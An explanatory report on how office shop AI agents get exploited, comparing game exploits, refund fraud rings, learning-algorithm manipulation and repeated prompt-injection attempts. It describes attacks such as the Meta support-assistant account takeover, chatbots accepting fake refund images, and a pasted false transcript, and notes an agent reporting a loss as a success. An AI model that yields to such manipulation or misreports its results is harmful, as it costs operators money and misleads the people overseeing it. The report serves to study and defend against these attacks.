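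The flaw had probably existed since starbases arrived in November 2004, but players used it only on a small scale until 2007. Then the goods became more valuable, and the corporations that knew about the flaw expanded while keeping it secret. By December 2008, seven corporations were running 232 of these reactors at 178 starbases. Three of the corporations had made 88% of the profit, which CCP estimated at 6 to 12 trillion ISK in total.

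A player's report finally exposed the scheme, though five days passed before anyone at CCP read it. Engadget's *Rumored four-year, multi-trillion ISK exploit in EVE Online* (2008) relayed an anonymous banned player's claim that somebody had told CCP in 2004. CCP found no report that old, but it found two from October 2005 and one from October 2007. Staff had treated each as a separate technical problem. They closed one because they couldn't reproduce the fault, and they filed the 2007 report as an exploit but didn't investigate further. CCP therefore took at least three years to respond, counting from the earliest report it found.

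The scheme did not stand out in market figures either, because the profit came to less than 1% of a year's trade and demand for the goods was rising anyway. CCP saw the effect only when it looked at the ten biggest exploiters' sales of individual goods.

Once CCP understood the flaw, it changed the code to check every reactor and searched its database for reactors that were producing without any supply. Staff destroyed all 178 starbases and removed ships, money and other property. They banned 134 accounts, including some that had only moved the goods or hidden the profits. CCP also began to monitor individual goods for unusual trading and changed how it handled reports.

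The largest operation was selling its proceeds to other players for real money. Sharing the secret would have hurt it, because more sellers would have lowered prices and made discovery more likely. Colleagues getting free snacks have little reason to be so secretive, but if an office agent handled something scarce, such as travel upgrades or a fixed bonus budget, its users might behave more like the corporations in EVE. We can't tell from this case how common such secrets are, because researchers and companies learn only about the ones somebody reveals.

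### How cheating spreads among players

In *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization*, Kim and Tsvetkova (2020) looked for the opposite process, in which one person's cheating leads others to cheat. They analysed more than 1.1 million matches of PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, a shooting game in which up to 100 people fight until one player or team is left. Cheaters use forbidden software that, for example, aims for them or lets them see through walls. Of nearly two million players in March 2019, the game's company banned 6,161 for cheating.

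The researchers counted how often players started cheating within seven days of seeing someone cheat or being killed by a cheater. To find out how often this would happen by chance, they shuffled the players within each match 1,000 times and counted again. The number of new cheaters was higher than expected by chance only among players who had both seen cheating and been killed by cheaters, and the evidence was most consistent when each had happened at least twice.

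These results are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. The company recorded when it banned a cheater but not when the cheating began, so for about 70% of cheaters the researchers assumed the cheating started two days before the ban. They also counted cheaters the company never caught as honest players. Their method can't measure the size of the effect.

Observation should have a stronger effect in an office than in this game, because a message in a shared channel shows colleagues exactly what to write, while watching a cheater doesn't teach a player how to get the software. But a colleague's discount rarely harms anyone else in the office, so there is less anger to pass on.

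Kim and Tsvetkova also set out to study strangers, so they kept teams together when shuffling to keep friends' influence on each other from affecting the result. Thousands of teams had two or more cheaters, and earlier research they cite found that players with more cheating friends were more likely to start cheating. Friends may persuade each other, or people willing to cheat may become friends. This question is unresolved, and for a group of colleagues it matters more than what happens among strangers.

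### Where the comparison fails

A Go game has a clear winner, so a record of 14 wins in 15 games is easy to interpret. A shop agent's operator first has to decide what counts as a loss, because some discounts are good business. An operator who relies on the agent's own reports may also miss a loss, since in the happy hour the agent reported the sale of credit as a success.

The bots in Arena also stayed the same from one game to the next. A language agent's answers vary by chance, which makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. If a tactic succeeded one time in five before the repair, the operator would need to see it fail 21 times in a row before the chance of such a run, if the repair had done nothing, fell below 1%. The operator would also have to check that the agent's memory had not changed between attempts.

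Exact rules did not help CCP catch the exploit for years, because nobody was looking for reactors that produced goods without supplies. When its staff did look, a single search found every reactor still being used to exploit the flaw. An operator could search a shop's records the same way for store credit that nobody paid for. Refunds that customers obtained with a false story would be much harder to find, because they may look exactly like deserved refunds in the records.

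## What do fraud rings show about groups that adapt to controls?

A fraud ring is a group of people who repeatedly cheat businesses together. Its members want profit, as did the corporations that kept the EVE Online flaw secret, and they change their methods when a business blocks one. In refund fraud, a customer might claim that a parcel never arrived, then keep both the goods and the refund. This usually depends on persuading whoever handles customers' requests, as customers did with the shop agents.

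### Refund fraud as a paid service

*Having Your Cake and Eating It* (Sun, Oest and colleagues, 2021) studied four online forums where people sold refund fraud as a service. It found 2,251 sellers and 264 targeted retailers. The buyer placed an order, and the seller talked the retailer's customer service into refunding it. Sellers usually charged 15% to 30% of the order's value. Other forum members supplied stolen shopping accounts or forged documents, or resold the goods, so nobody had to learn every part of the fraud.

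Some newcomers learned quickly. Among 94 novices who posted about both failures and successes, half reported their first failure within 11 days of joining and their first success within 47. Another 116 people started as buyers and later became sellers, half of them within 67 days. These figures leave out everyone who gave up or never posted, so they don't show how fast most newcomers learn.

Small claims can be an easy way to test what a retailer will accept, because some platforms barely examine them. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers. One worker said that the platform approved almost all claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3) and treated them as an internal loss. A merchant said that a normal account's first few refund requests went straight through. Both rules make sense for a single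 customer, but fifty accounts that each claim 20 yuan can collect 1,000 yuan without close review.

Once a method works, the seller reuses it. One leading seller in the study by Sun and colleagues advertised a list of 157 retailers, with the largest order the seller could get refunded at each and how long it would take. Such lists reflect each seller's own experience. One seller offered refunds on Walmart orders of up to $30,000, while another had a limit of $600.

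When a method stops working, forum members help each other replace it. One member kept failing when a retailer asked for proof of purchase. Others replied that the member's cover story no longer worked well in the UK and suggested a forged receipt.

Court cases show that refund fraud services can run for years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ten Members of International Cyber Fraud Ring Indicted for “Refund Fraud” Scheme* describes the Artemis Refund Group, which operated from April 2019 to October 2023 and tailored its methods to each retailer. Hundreds of customers placed thousands of orders through it. KRMG's *11 individuals involved in refund fraud ring targeting online retailers receive sentences* reports that eleven people later pleaded guilty. The IRS's *Pennsylvania man sentenced to prison for fraudulent refund scheme* (2025) describes another service that ran for five years. Prosecutors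 are more likely to pursue services that grow large, so these cases probably overstate how long a typical one lasts.

Rings also exploit promotions. People interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said that groups register many accounts to collect discounts meant for individuals. Some buy enough to qualify for a bulk discount, then return most of the order and keep the rest at the lower price. The customer who bought $50,000 of store credit in the happy hour also combined steps that the shop had allowed separately.

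Sun and colleagues describe a trick that is especially relevant to agents with poor memory. Sellers phone customer service twice and tell the second employee that the first already agreed to a refund. The second employee is in much the same position as the agent Ash, which had no record of its own to check a pasted transcript against. The researchers recommend that retailers keep complete logs of earlier decisions.

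### What happened after chip cards

Payment cards provide the clearest figures on displacement. Chip cards are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe. Many countries introduced them in the 2000s, and fraud in remote purchases, such as those made online, rose significantly right afterwards. The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, attributes this to fraudsters switching to remote purchases because nobody has to present the card.

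The gap is still large. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) gives fraud rates for 2023, shown here as cents lost per $100 spent.

| Region | In-person purchases | Remote purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1.0 | 19.2 |
| European Economic Area | 0.7 | 10.3 |

These are rates, so the growth of online shopping can't explain the gap by itself. But figures for a single year can't show how much remote fraud moved from shops and how much would have happened anyway.

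In the United States, however, most of the rise in remote fraud on one group of debit card networks came before the country adopted chip cards in 2015. According to the Kansas City Fed, this fraud rose from 2.1 to 8.5 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, rose by less than 3 cents over the next two years, and then fell. Someone who compared only 2013 with 2017 would have blamed chip cards for the increase.

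The bank suggests that American fraudsters had less reason to switch, because they could still copy the magnetic stripe that cards also carried. Hayashi's figures fit this explanation. In 2023, in-person debit card fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard still cost 14.2 cents per $100, about fourteen times the Australian rate for all cards.

Displacement therefore seems to depend on how completely a control closes the old route. An operator has to measure every route through which value can leave to detect it, because refunds and credits can rise as discounts fall, as they did in Anthropic's shop.

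Offenders may also keep using the same method and forge whatever a new control requires. In 2021, Sun and colleagues suggested that retailers ask for a police report when a customer says a parcel never arrived, because fraudsters avoid contact with the police. Five years later, Amazon sued a Telegram group called RBK for allegedly using fake police reports to obtain more than $4 million in products (Shopifreaks, *Amazon sued a Kazakhstan-based scam ring that used fake police reports*, 2026). If the allegation is true, requiring a police report deters fraudsters only while they believe someone will check it.

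### Why fraud detection gets worse over time

A fraud detection model learns from past cases that investigators have labelled as honest or fraudulent, then looks for similar patterns in new claims. It catches offenders who keep using a familiar pattern but misses those who change it, so the remaining fraud looks less and less like the training data.

Suppose a model catches 90% of claims made with an old method and 20% of those made with a new one. While the old method accounts for 90% of fraud, the model catches

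0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%

If offenders then switch until the old method accounts for only 30%, the same model catches

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

The operator may not notice this drop. Investigators mostly label the fraud they find, so a model can look accurate on labelled cases while missing most new fraud. Labels also arrive late if a retailer discovers the fraud weeks after paying the refund.

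Offenders can imitate honest customers too. Sun and colleagues found that sellers preferred accounts with long order histories and few earlier claims, which retailers tend to trust. The Chinese merchants could find a reused photo by searching for earlier copies, but this does not work if a fraudster generates a new picture of mould or a cracked shoe for every claim.

Stricter checks also burden honest customers. In a survey by Sun and colleagues, about a quarter of participants objected to providing extra proof, partly because they felt the retailer was questioning their honesty.

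### Finding groups whose members look innocent

A single refund claim for a broken phone case is weak evidence of fraud, so investigators look for connections between accounts, such as a shared device, payment card or delivery address. Two accounts at one address may belong to a couple, but if most of the 190 possible pairs among twenty accounts are connected, one person or group probably controls them.

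The content of claims can also connect accounts. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues that somebody had used the same altered photo to claim compensation from four shops at once. Merchants compare suspicious pictures in group chats, where they can spot repeated backgrounds and defects that no single shop would notice.

Timing provides evidence even when accounts share no device or address. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe a method called SynchroTrap in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. It looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same things at about the same time:

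1. The system records who did something, when, and what the action involved, such as the page they liked or the internet address they used.
2. It counts two accounts' actions as a match if they involved the same thing and happened within a set period of each other.
3. For each pair of accounts, it divides the number of matching actions by the number of distinct actions the two took in total. If each took ten actions and eight matched, the similarity is 8 ÷ (10 + 10 − 8), or about 0.67.
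4. It links pairs whose similarity is above a threshold and flags large groups of linked accounts.

Facebook and Instagram used SynchroTrap on five types of activity, including likes and logins. In one month it found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 large campaigns. Checks at Facebook confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts flagged for each type were malicious, but the 99% figure doesn't measure how many malicious accounts the system missed. A ring can avoid detection by spreading its actions over more time or more accounts, but this makes the fraud slower or more expensive.

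### Eight refunds among twenty accounts

A retailer can calculate how surprising a cluster of refund claims would be if the customers had acted independently. Suppose 2% of customers normally claim a refund in a given week, and eight of twenty linked accounts do so. On average, twenty such customers would make 0.4 claims. The probability of eight or more is

Σ (from *k* = 8 to 20) C(20, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁹

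or about 2.6 in a billion. Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* accounts from twenty. Coincidence is therefore an extremely poor explanation, but the result does not mean that the chance of innocence is 2.6 in a billion.

The twenty customers may live in the same student residence and have bought the same kettle from a faulty batch. If the fault gives each of them a 50% chance of claiming a refund that week, the probability of eight or more claims is about 87%. Even if such a fault affected the group only one week in a thousand, it would produce eight or more claims over 300,000 times as often as coincidence would. The coincidence calculation fails because it multiplies the customers' probabilities as if their claims were independent.

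The usual rate of claims also matters. *Refunded but Rewarded* (2026) cites return rates of more than 30% to 40% for online fashion. If each of the twenty customers had a 30% chance of returning something, eight or more would do so about 23% of the time, even without fraud or a faulty batch.

A retailer can check whether a group's refunds have an innocent shared cause by looking at unconnected customers who bought the same product. If those customers also claim refunds unusually often, the product is probably at fault. The retailer should also define the linked group before looking at refunds, because someone who starts with eight refunds and searches for anything those customers share will usually find something.

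### Organised fraud against AI customer service

No court record yet appears to describe a ring that got refunds by persuading a language model agent. The closest evidence comes from the Chinese interviews. One platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that chatbots handling disputes often mistook AI-generated images for evidence of real quality problems. A merchant said the system accepted simple descriptions and issued refunds immediately. Other interviewees described coordinated professional groups, but it's unclear from the interviews how often those groups targeted chatbots, and the researchers did not interview any fraudsters.

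In the best-documented attack on an AI support tool, in spring 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts by resetting the passwords. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April. Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May.

On that day, according to Krebs on Security (2026), the method began to spread on several Telegram channels, and attackers defaced prominent accounts. The timing suggests that others had been using the method more quietly before it was publicized. Attackers had a reason to keep it secret, since they claimed to have taken short account names that could be resold for more than half a million dollars.

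Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) reports that the company switched off the tool the same day. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, members of the same channels claimed two days later that the method still worked.

Meta says the AI tool worked as intended and blames separate code that failed to check whether the new email address belonged to the account. If so, attackers had little need to persuade the assistant, because it could send the reset link to an unverified address. The case is good evidence of how a tactic spreads and how long it can go unnoticed, but weaker evidence that groups are getting better at manipulating agents.

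Other reports are harder to interpret. Modern Retail (2026) reports that fraudsters are using language models to write waves of angry messages that push customer service into giving refunds, but this tactic could work on human staff as well as on AI. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a customer who reportedly spent an hour talking a small British firm's chatbot into an 80% discount. That story comes from a social media post and involves only one person.

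### How office users differ from a ring

Fraud rings differ from colleagues who joke with a shop agent in an open channel. A ring has to hide from the retailer and earn enough to pay its members, while the colleagues don't try to hide and the shop usually loses a few snacks to them. A ring can also abandon an account or move to another retailer. Office staff normally have one identity and one agent, so when an operator blocks their favourite tactic, they can only try another on the same agent or lose interest.

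Methods for finding hidden links would also work badly in an office. Everyone there shares an address and probably a network, and one message about free crisps can lead twenty people to send the same request within minutes. SynchroTrap might flag the whole department, even though nobody was hiding a connection. The operator already knows that these users are connected, and has to find out whether they are exploiting the agent or responding to an offer it made.

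## Should an agent that meets the same people again adapt to them or keep fixed rules?

Staff who use the same agent for months can influence its later offers by how they behave now. Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which the same players face the same kind of choice many times and can respond to what the others did before. An agent that learns from its customers can find out what they like and what they will pay, but customers who know that it learns can mislead it.

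### Three days without a snack

Suppose a customer values a snack at $3 on each of 20 days. The agent starts at $2.50 and lowers the price by $0.50 after each refusal. Each purchase leaves the customer better off by $3 minus the price.

| Days refused at the start | Price afterwards | Customer's total gain | Shop's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.50 | $10 | $50 |
| 1 | $2.00 | $19 | $38 |
| 2 | $1.50 | $27 | $27 |
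| 3 | $1.00 | $34 | $17 |

Refusing for three days more than triples the customer's gain and costs the shop two-thirds of its revenue. A fourth refusal would increase the gain further, unless the agent has a minimum price. If the price stayed at $2.50 whatever the customer did, refusing for three days would instead reduce their gain from $10 to $8.50.

The agent's rule is reasonable, since a refusal usually does mean that the price is too high, and this customer never says anything false. Over *n* days, the customer gains 0.5*n* dollars by buying every day and 2(*n* − 3) dollars by refusing on the first three days and then buying, so refusing first gains more only if the customer stays at least five days.

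If 20 such customers share one price and one of them refuses to buy for three days, the other 19 keep buying as the price falls and gain $37 each, $3 more than the one who refused. The shop takes in $454 instead of $1,000. Each customer would rather someone else refuse, which may protect the shop a little, but three colleagues could take one day each. Someone who really thinks the snack is worth only $1 would lower the price in the same way, and the agent couldn't tell the difference.

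### Regret and what it misses

Researchers who study learning programs usually judge them by their regret:

regret = total from the best single choice − total the learner actually got

A learner has "no regret" if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. In the snack example, the agent recorded a customer refusing $1.50 and accepting $1. On that evidence, the best single price was $1, which would have earned $20. The agent earned $17, so its regret is only $3.

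But the customer was willing to pay $3 a day, or $60 in total. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) therefore defines strategic regret as the revenue the best fixed price would have earned from a buyer who never refused a price they were willing to pay, minus the seller's actual revenue. Here it is $60 − $17 = $43.

In their model, a seller offers one buyer a price in each of *T* rounds. The buyer's values come from a fixed distribution that only the buyer knows. The seller announces its learning method in advance, and the buyer responds in whatever way pays best in the long run. The buyer may care less about later rounds, so that each round counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is at most 1. The weights add up to

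*T*<sub>γ</sub> = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ<sup>*T*−1</sup>

Amin and colleagues proved that for any learning method there is some buyer against whom the seller's strategic regret is at least *T*<sub>γ</sub>/12, when values range from 0 to 1. For a fully patient buyer, *T*<sub>γ</sub> equals the number of rounds, *T*, so the seller's average loss per round never shrinks to zero. For a snack worth at most $3 and sold daily for 20 days, this worst-case loss is at least $5.

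The proof shows that, against a fully patient buyer, a seller who learns can do no better than one who ignores the past. This doesn't make a fixed price the better choice, since a seller who sets one without knowing what the buyer would pay can also lose money every day.

Learning does work against impatient buyers. If each day mattered half as much to the snack customer as the day before, buying daily would be worth about $1 to them, and refusing for three days would be worth about $0.50. Amin and colleagues also analysed a rule much like the snack agent's, which cuts the price by a fixed percentage after each refusal. They found that this rule has no strategic regret in the long run if the buyer is impatient enough and the cuts are small. Their formula gives cuts of about 18% for 20 rounds and 5% for 400. Office staff who expect to walk past the same machine for a year are probably too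 patient for this to help much.

### How to exploit a learner that has no regret

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a player can gain from playing against a learner in games other than pricing. They assumed two players who each have a limited number of actions and value all rounds equally. They also assumed that the learner has no action that some alternative always matches or beats.

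Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what the other player, called the optimizer, would get per round by committing to an announced strategy and letting the learner choose its best reply. The optimizer can get almost this much from any no-regret learner. Whether it can get more depends on how the learner uses its experience. Many common methods are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose the action with the best total record so far. Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which the optimizer can get more than the Stackelberg value from a mean-based learner. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second.

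| Optimizer's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer can't earn more than 0 per round by announcing a strategy. But over 100 rounds, it can play Top 50 times and then switch to Bottom. In the first half, the learner settles on Left, and the record for Middle falls to −50. After the switch, Left starts losing points and the learner soon abandons it. Middle would now earn 1 per round, but its record is 50 points behind, so the learner chooses Right. The optimizer earns 2 per round until almost the end, or about 100 in total.

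The learner finishes with about 0. Playing Middle or Right throughout would also have earned about 0, so it has almost no regret. The loss does show up in a stricter measure, swap regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Playing Middle whenever it played Right would have earned about 50 more.

Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, an optimizer can't get more than the Stackelberg value per round from a learner with no swap regret. The same limit holds if the learner has only two actions or if the players' interests are exactly opposed. A shop and its customers are in a riskier position than chess opponents, because both want a sale and disagree only about its terms. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) adds the converse, that a no-regret learner nobody can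 manipulate must also have no swap regret.

Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* why the stricter kind of learner escapes the trap. This learner keeps a separate record for each action it takes, so switching to Right starts a new record, in which Middle immediately looks better. A shop agent makes the mean-based mistake if it judges today's refund requests by months of earlier good behaviour. Sellers of refund fraud relied on this when they chose accounts with long order histories.

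Hartline notes that the protection can take effect very slowly and that games with private information need a stronger condition. It may also fail when there are several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives an example in which two learners each have no swap regret, but someone who profits when they disagree can still manipulate them jointly. An operator who adds a second agent as a supervisor therefore can't assume the two are safe together, even if each is safe alone.

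A month is also too short for this theory to guarantee much. For one common method choosing among six prices up to $3, Hartline's formula guarantees only that average regret stays below $1.80 a day over 20 days. Over 2,000 days, that limit would fall to $0.18 a day.

Language models can behave like these algorithms. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that their regret often grew more slowly than the number of rounds, both in decision problems and in repeated games. Slow regret growth alone wouldn't protect them from exploitation, as the example with three actions shows.

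*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested manipulation with two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. One copy learned after every 20-round game of the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the other learned only after several games, so its training rewarded it for changing how its opponent learned. When both copies learned after every game, they stopped cooperating and got 1 point each per round. The manipulating copy got 3.96 points per round and left its opponent with 0.10. During training, it had cooperated just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then slowly stopped.

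This experiment retrained the victim's model, whereas a shop agent usually learns through its notes. The players also had only two moves and couldn't talk. The experiment shows that an attacker can target a language model's learning, but not that office staff could do the same to a much larger model.

### What one concession tells everyone

The agent also teaches its customers what to expect. The classic model of this is Selten's 1978 chain-store problem. A chain has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn, a local challenger decides whether to open a rival shop. The challenger profits if the chain gives way, but both lose money if the chain starts a price war. Later challengers see what happened to earlier ones.

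In the last town, the chain has no later challengers to scare off, so it will give way. The challenger in the second-to-last town knows that fighting there can't change this, so the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every challenger enters, even though it seems obvious that the chain should fight early to scare off the rest.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about the chain's preferences reverses this result. Suppose challengers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain prefers to fight. An ordinary chain will then fight to preserve that doubt, and in their example challengers stay out as long as more than ten towns remain. If the chain gives way once, every later challenger takes it as proof of weakness and enters. The same holds for a single challenger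 who can try repeatedly.

A shop agent can be in the chain's position if refusing a discount risks losing a sale, but asking for a discount is much cheaper than opening a shop. Suppose it takes five cents' worth of effort and the discount is worth $1. A customer then gains $0.95 if the agent agrees and loses $0.05 if it refuses. In the model, a challenger with *n* rounds left stays out if the doubt is greater than *b<sup>n</sup>*, where *b* is the gain from a concession on a scale where a refusal leaves the challenger 1 worse off. In the original example, *b* is 0.5, and for the customer it is 0.95:

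0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.95¹³⁵ ≈ 0.00098

The same doubt that deters challengers with ten rounds left deters these customers only while at least 135 requests remain. It doesn't deter people who enjoy asking, and the newsroom reporter who sent more than 140 messages seems to be one of them. Kreps and Wilson also considered challengers like this, who prefer to enter even if the chain fights and so always enter.

The model also requires the agent to give enough weight to later customers. A chain that gives them too little weight concedes to the first challenger, roughly as the office shop did when it restored its discounts within days.

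A language model's answers vary by chance, so even a model that refuses 95% of requests will sometimes give in without any change in its policy. One concession therefore doesn't prove as much as it does in Kreps and Wilson's model, where a chain that prefers to fight never gives way. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that models acting as buyers, especially small ones, sometimes reversed their earlier offers, which made it unclear how much they would pay.

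Customers who understand this would look at how often the agent gives in. Suppose they think it equally likely that the agent is firm and grants 5% of requests, or soft and grants 50%. After one concession, they should think it ten times as likely to be soft as firm. Each refusal then roughly halves those odds, so after four refusals the agent is more likely to be firm. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) supports this more hopeful view by showing that a patient player can still benefit from a reputation if the results others see are enough to identify its strategy.

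However, colleagues may hear about every discount but few of the refusals, and then the agent's reputation never recovers. They may also learn about the agent elsewhere, for example by reading about the same model online. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, added such outside information to the chain-store game and found that it weakens the incentive to build a reputation. Some challengers may then keep entering no matter how long the game lasts.

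Reputation theory therefore applies only partly to a shop agent. It gives the agent a good reason to avoid visible concessions, but it doesn't strongly suggest that refusals will stop people from asking.

### When fixed rules do worse

A fixed price helps only if it is roughly right. If the customer really values the snack at $2, a shop that never moves from $2.50 earns nothing in 20 days. The adaptive agent loses one sale, drops to $2 and earns $38. But a shop charging $2 from the start would earn $40 from this customer, and the same from the one who values the snack at $3 and would otherwise have held out for a lower price. In this example, adapting helps the shop find the $2 price, but continuing to adjust afterwards costs the shop money.

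Bargaining experiments provide stronger support for adapting. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the most successful sellers started with prices far above their costs and lowered them gradually. Different buyers paid different prices, and nearly all possible deals closed. Buyers that conceded quickly, in the same way every time, did badly. But colleagues who compare prices would soon find out who had paid least, and customers in the office shop used this kind of information to ask for more.

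Returning customers can also work out a fixed rule by testing it. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), an agent spends a simulated year buying from suppliers, each with a secret lowest price that stays the same. The agent does best if it remembers the lowest price it has won and starts the next negotiation there or below. If a seller answered truthfully and its lowest price were one of 60 possible amounts, a customer could find it with six yes-or-no offers, because 2⁶ is 64. Finding the lowest price does the seller little harm if that price still covers its costs. Testing does more harm when the rule has a gap, as with the Chinese platform that approved nearly all small refund claims.

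Fixed rules also prevent legitimate exceptions. A shop that never changes a price in response to an argument would have ignored the customer who pointed out that the Coke Zero it was selling was free in the staff fridge.

### Designs in between

An operator can let an agent learn but make it harder for customers to profit from misleading it.

| Design | Why misleading it pays less | Main weakness |
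|---|---|---|
| Learn slowly or after a delay | The reward comes late | Patient customers wait, and honest feedback also takes longer to have an effect |
| Test several prices, then fix one for a set period | Holding out during the test means giving up purchases | Patient customers may still hold out |
| Set each customer's price from other people's purchases | Nobody can lower their own price | Colleagues can lower each other's |
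| Learn only from verified facts | Customers can't invent the facts | The facts may not include what customers want |
| Collect proposed changes for the operator to review | A person can look for coordinated behaviour | It takes staff time, and the operator can be wrong too |

In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) calculated how much it helps to delay the learner's use of each observation. If the delay is *D* rounds and a customer can gain at most 1 per round, the customer would give up at most γ<sup>*D*</sup>/(1 − γ) today to mislead the learner, where γ is the customer's discount factor per round. With one round a day, a delay of 51 days reduces this limit to 0.05 for a customer with γ = 0.9, but a customer with γ = 0.99 requires a delay of 757 days, just over two years.

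γ is below 1 partly because the customer may leave. But a group can outlast its members, and someone who is about to change jobs may still hold out as a favour to colleagues. So a delay that is long enough for each person separately could be too short for an office.

Amin and colleagues also analysed a method that tests prices in phases. In each phase, the seller tries each price a set number of times, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. By then, refusing a good price gains the buyer nothing, because it has no effect on later prices. The test has to be long enough to make refusing good prices during it costly, and the method again depends on buyers being impatient.

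They also point out that a buyer has no reason to hold out for a lower price if each buyer comes once and the price depends only on what earlier buyers did. In an office, the earlier buyers are friends and they come back. An operator with several sites could get closer to those conditions by testing prices in one office and using the results to set prices in another, provided that the two groups don't coordinate.

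Learning only from verified facts can still be unsafe if customers can easily influence those facts. The sales log correctly records the snack customer's refusals, but they are unsafe to learn from because the customer can easily choose to refuse. A supplier's price is a better basis for a decision because the customer can't normally change it. The agent can also use a customer's claim about a free drink in the fridge once somebody has checked the fridge.

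An operator who reviews changes in batches can check things the mathematical models leave out, such as whether the people who refused the snack at $2.50 were buying it at that price last month. Reviewing in batches also delays changes and lets the operator approve an honest exception without turning it into a rule.

Some lessons need less protection. Customers have little to gain from lying about which drinks they like, because the agent would then stock drinks they don't want. An agent can learn such preferences quickly, as long as it charges enough to cover its costs, which the first office agent failed to do with its tungsten cubes. Lessons about prices, refunds and credit need more protection, because customers' gains there often come at the shop's expense.

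## Why does a one-off test miss this, and what test would catch it?

A one-off test ends after a fixed number of attempts, but users of an office agent keep making requests. A failure too rare to show up in the test can therefore become likely over a few weeks of use. Once it happens, other users can repeat it.

### Rare failures and many attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

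1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose an attempt to exploit an agent succeeds once in a thousand times. A test of 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of finding the flaw. If 70 users, about as many as in the newsroom, each try once a day for three weeks, they make 1,470 attempts and have about a 77% chance of finding it.

Passing a short test is weak evidence that an agent is safe. An agent that gives in to 3% of attempts has about a 5% chance of refusing 100 in a row. If 70 users each tried once on the first day, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded. For an agent that gives in to only 0.1% of attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

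A failure rate of 0.1% is realistic for a recent model. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker generated. Even at 0.05%, the 70 users would have a 52% chance of at least one success within three weeks. Their chance of getting an undeserved discount is probably higher, because the shop agents were worse at refusing discounts than dangerous requests.

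The formula covers only the first success. A tester who finds a flaw reports it to the operator, but a user may tell colleagues instead. If the flaw costs the shop $20 per use and all 70 people use it once, the shop loses $1,400.

Without copying, 1,470 attempts would produce 1.47 successes on average and cost the shop about $29. If everyone copies the first success once before the operator blocks it, the average loss is 77% of $1,400, or about $1,080. Copying makes the flaw about 37 times as expensive in this example, even though the agent is no easier to fool.

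### How attempts depend on each other

Real attempts are not independent, because people try similar ideas and some agents are weaker than others. Suppose an operator runs 100 agents with different jobs. If each agent fails on 0.1% of attempts, 100 attempts on each will break about ten agents. If one agent fails on 10% of attempts and the other 99 never fail, the average is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts on each will break only one. In the second case, the formula overestimates how many agents will fail and underestimates how quickly the weak one will fail.

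People differ in the same way. In OpenAI's Arena, a single team won ten games in a row while almost everyone else lost.

AI companies report test results for new models in documents called system cards, which sometimes contain enough detail to check the formula. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four large companies in 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how attack success rose with the number of attempts.

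The table's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Claude Mythos 5 and two earlier models come from figures Anthropic published in June 2026. The results after 15 attempts come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026. The ranges allow for rounding in the one-attempt figures.

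| Model | Success after one attempt | Number of attempts | Independence predicts | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 100 | 4.9–13.9% | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.1% | 100 | 4.9–13.9% | 6.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.1% | 100 | 4.9–13.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 7.9–9.3% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.1–6.5% | 4.8% |
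| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.7–2.2% | 1.0% |

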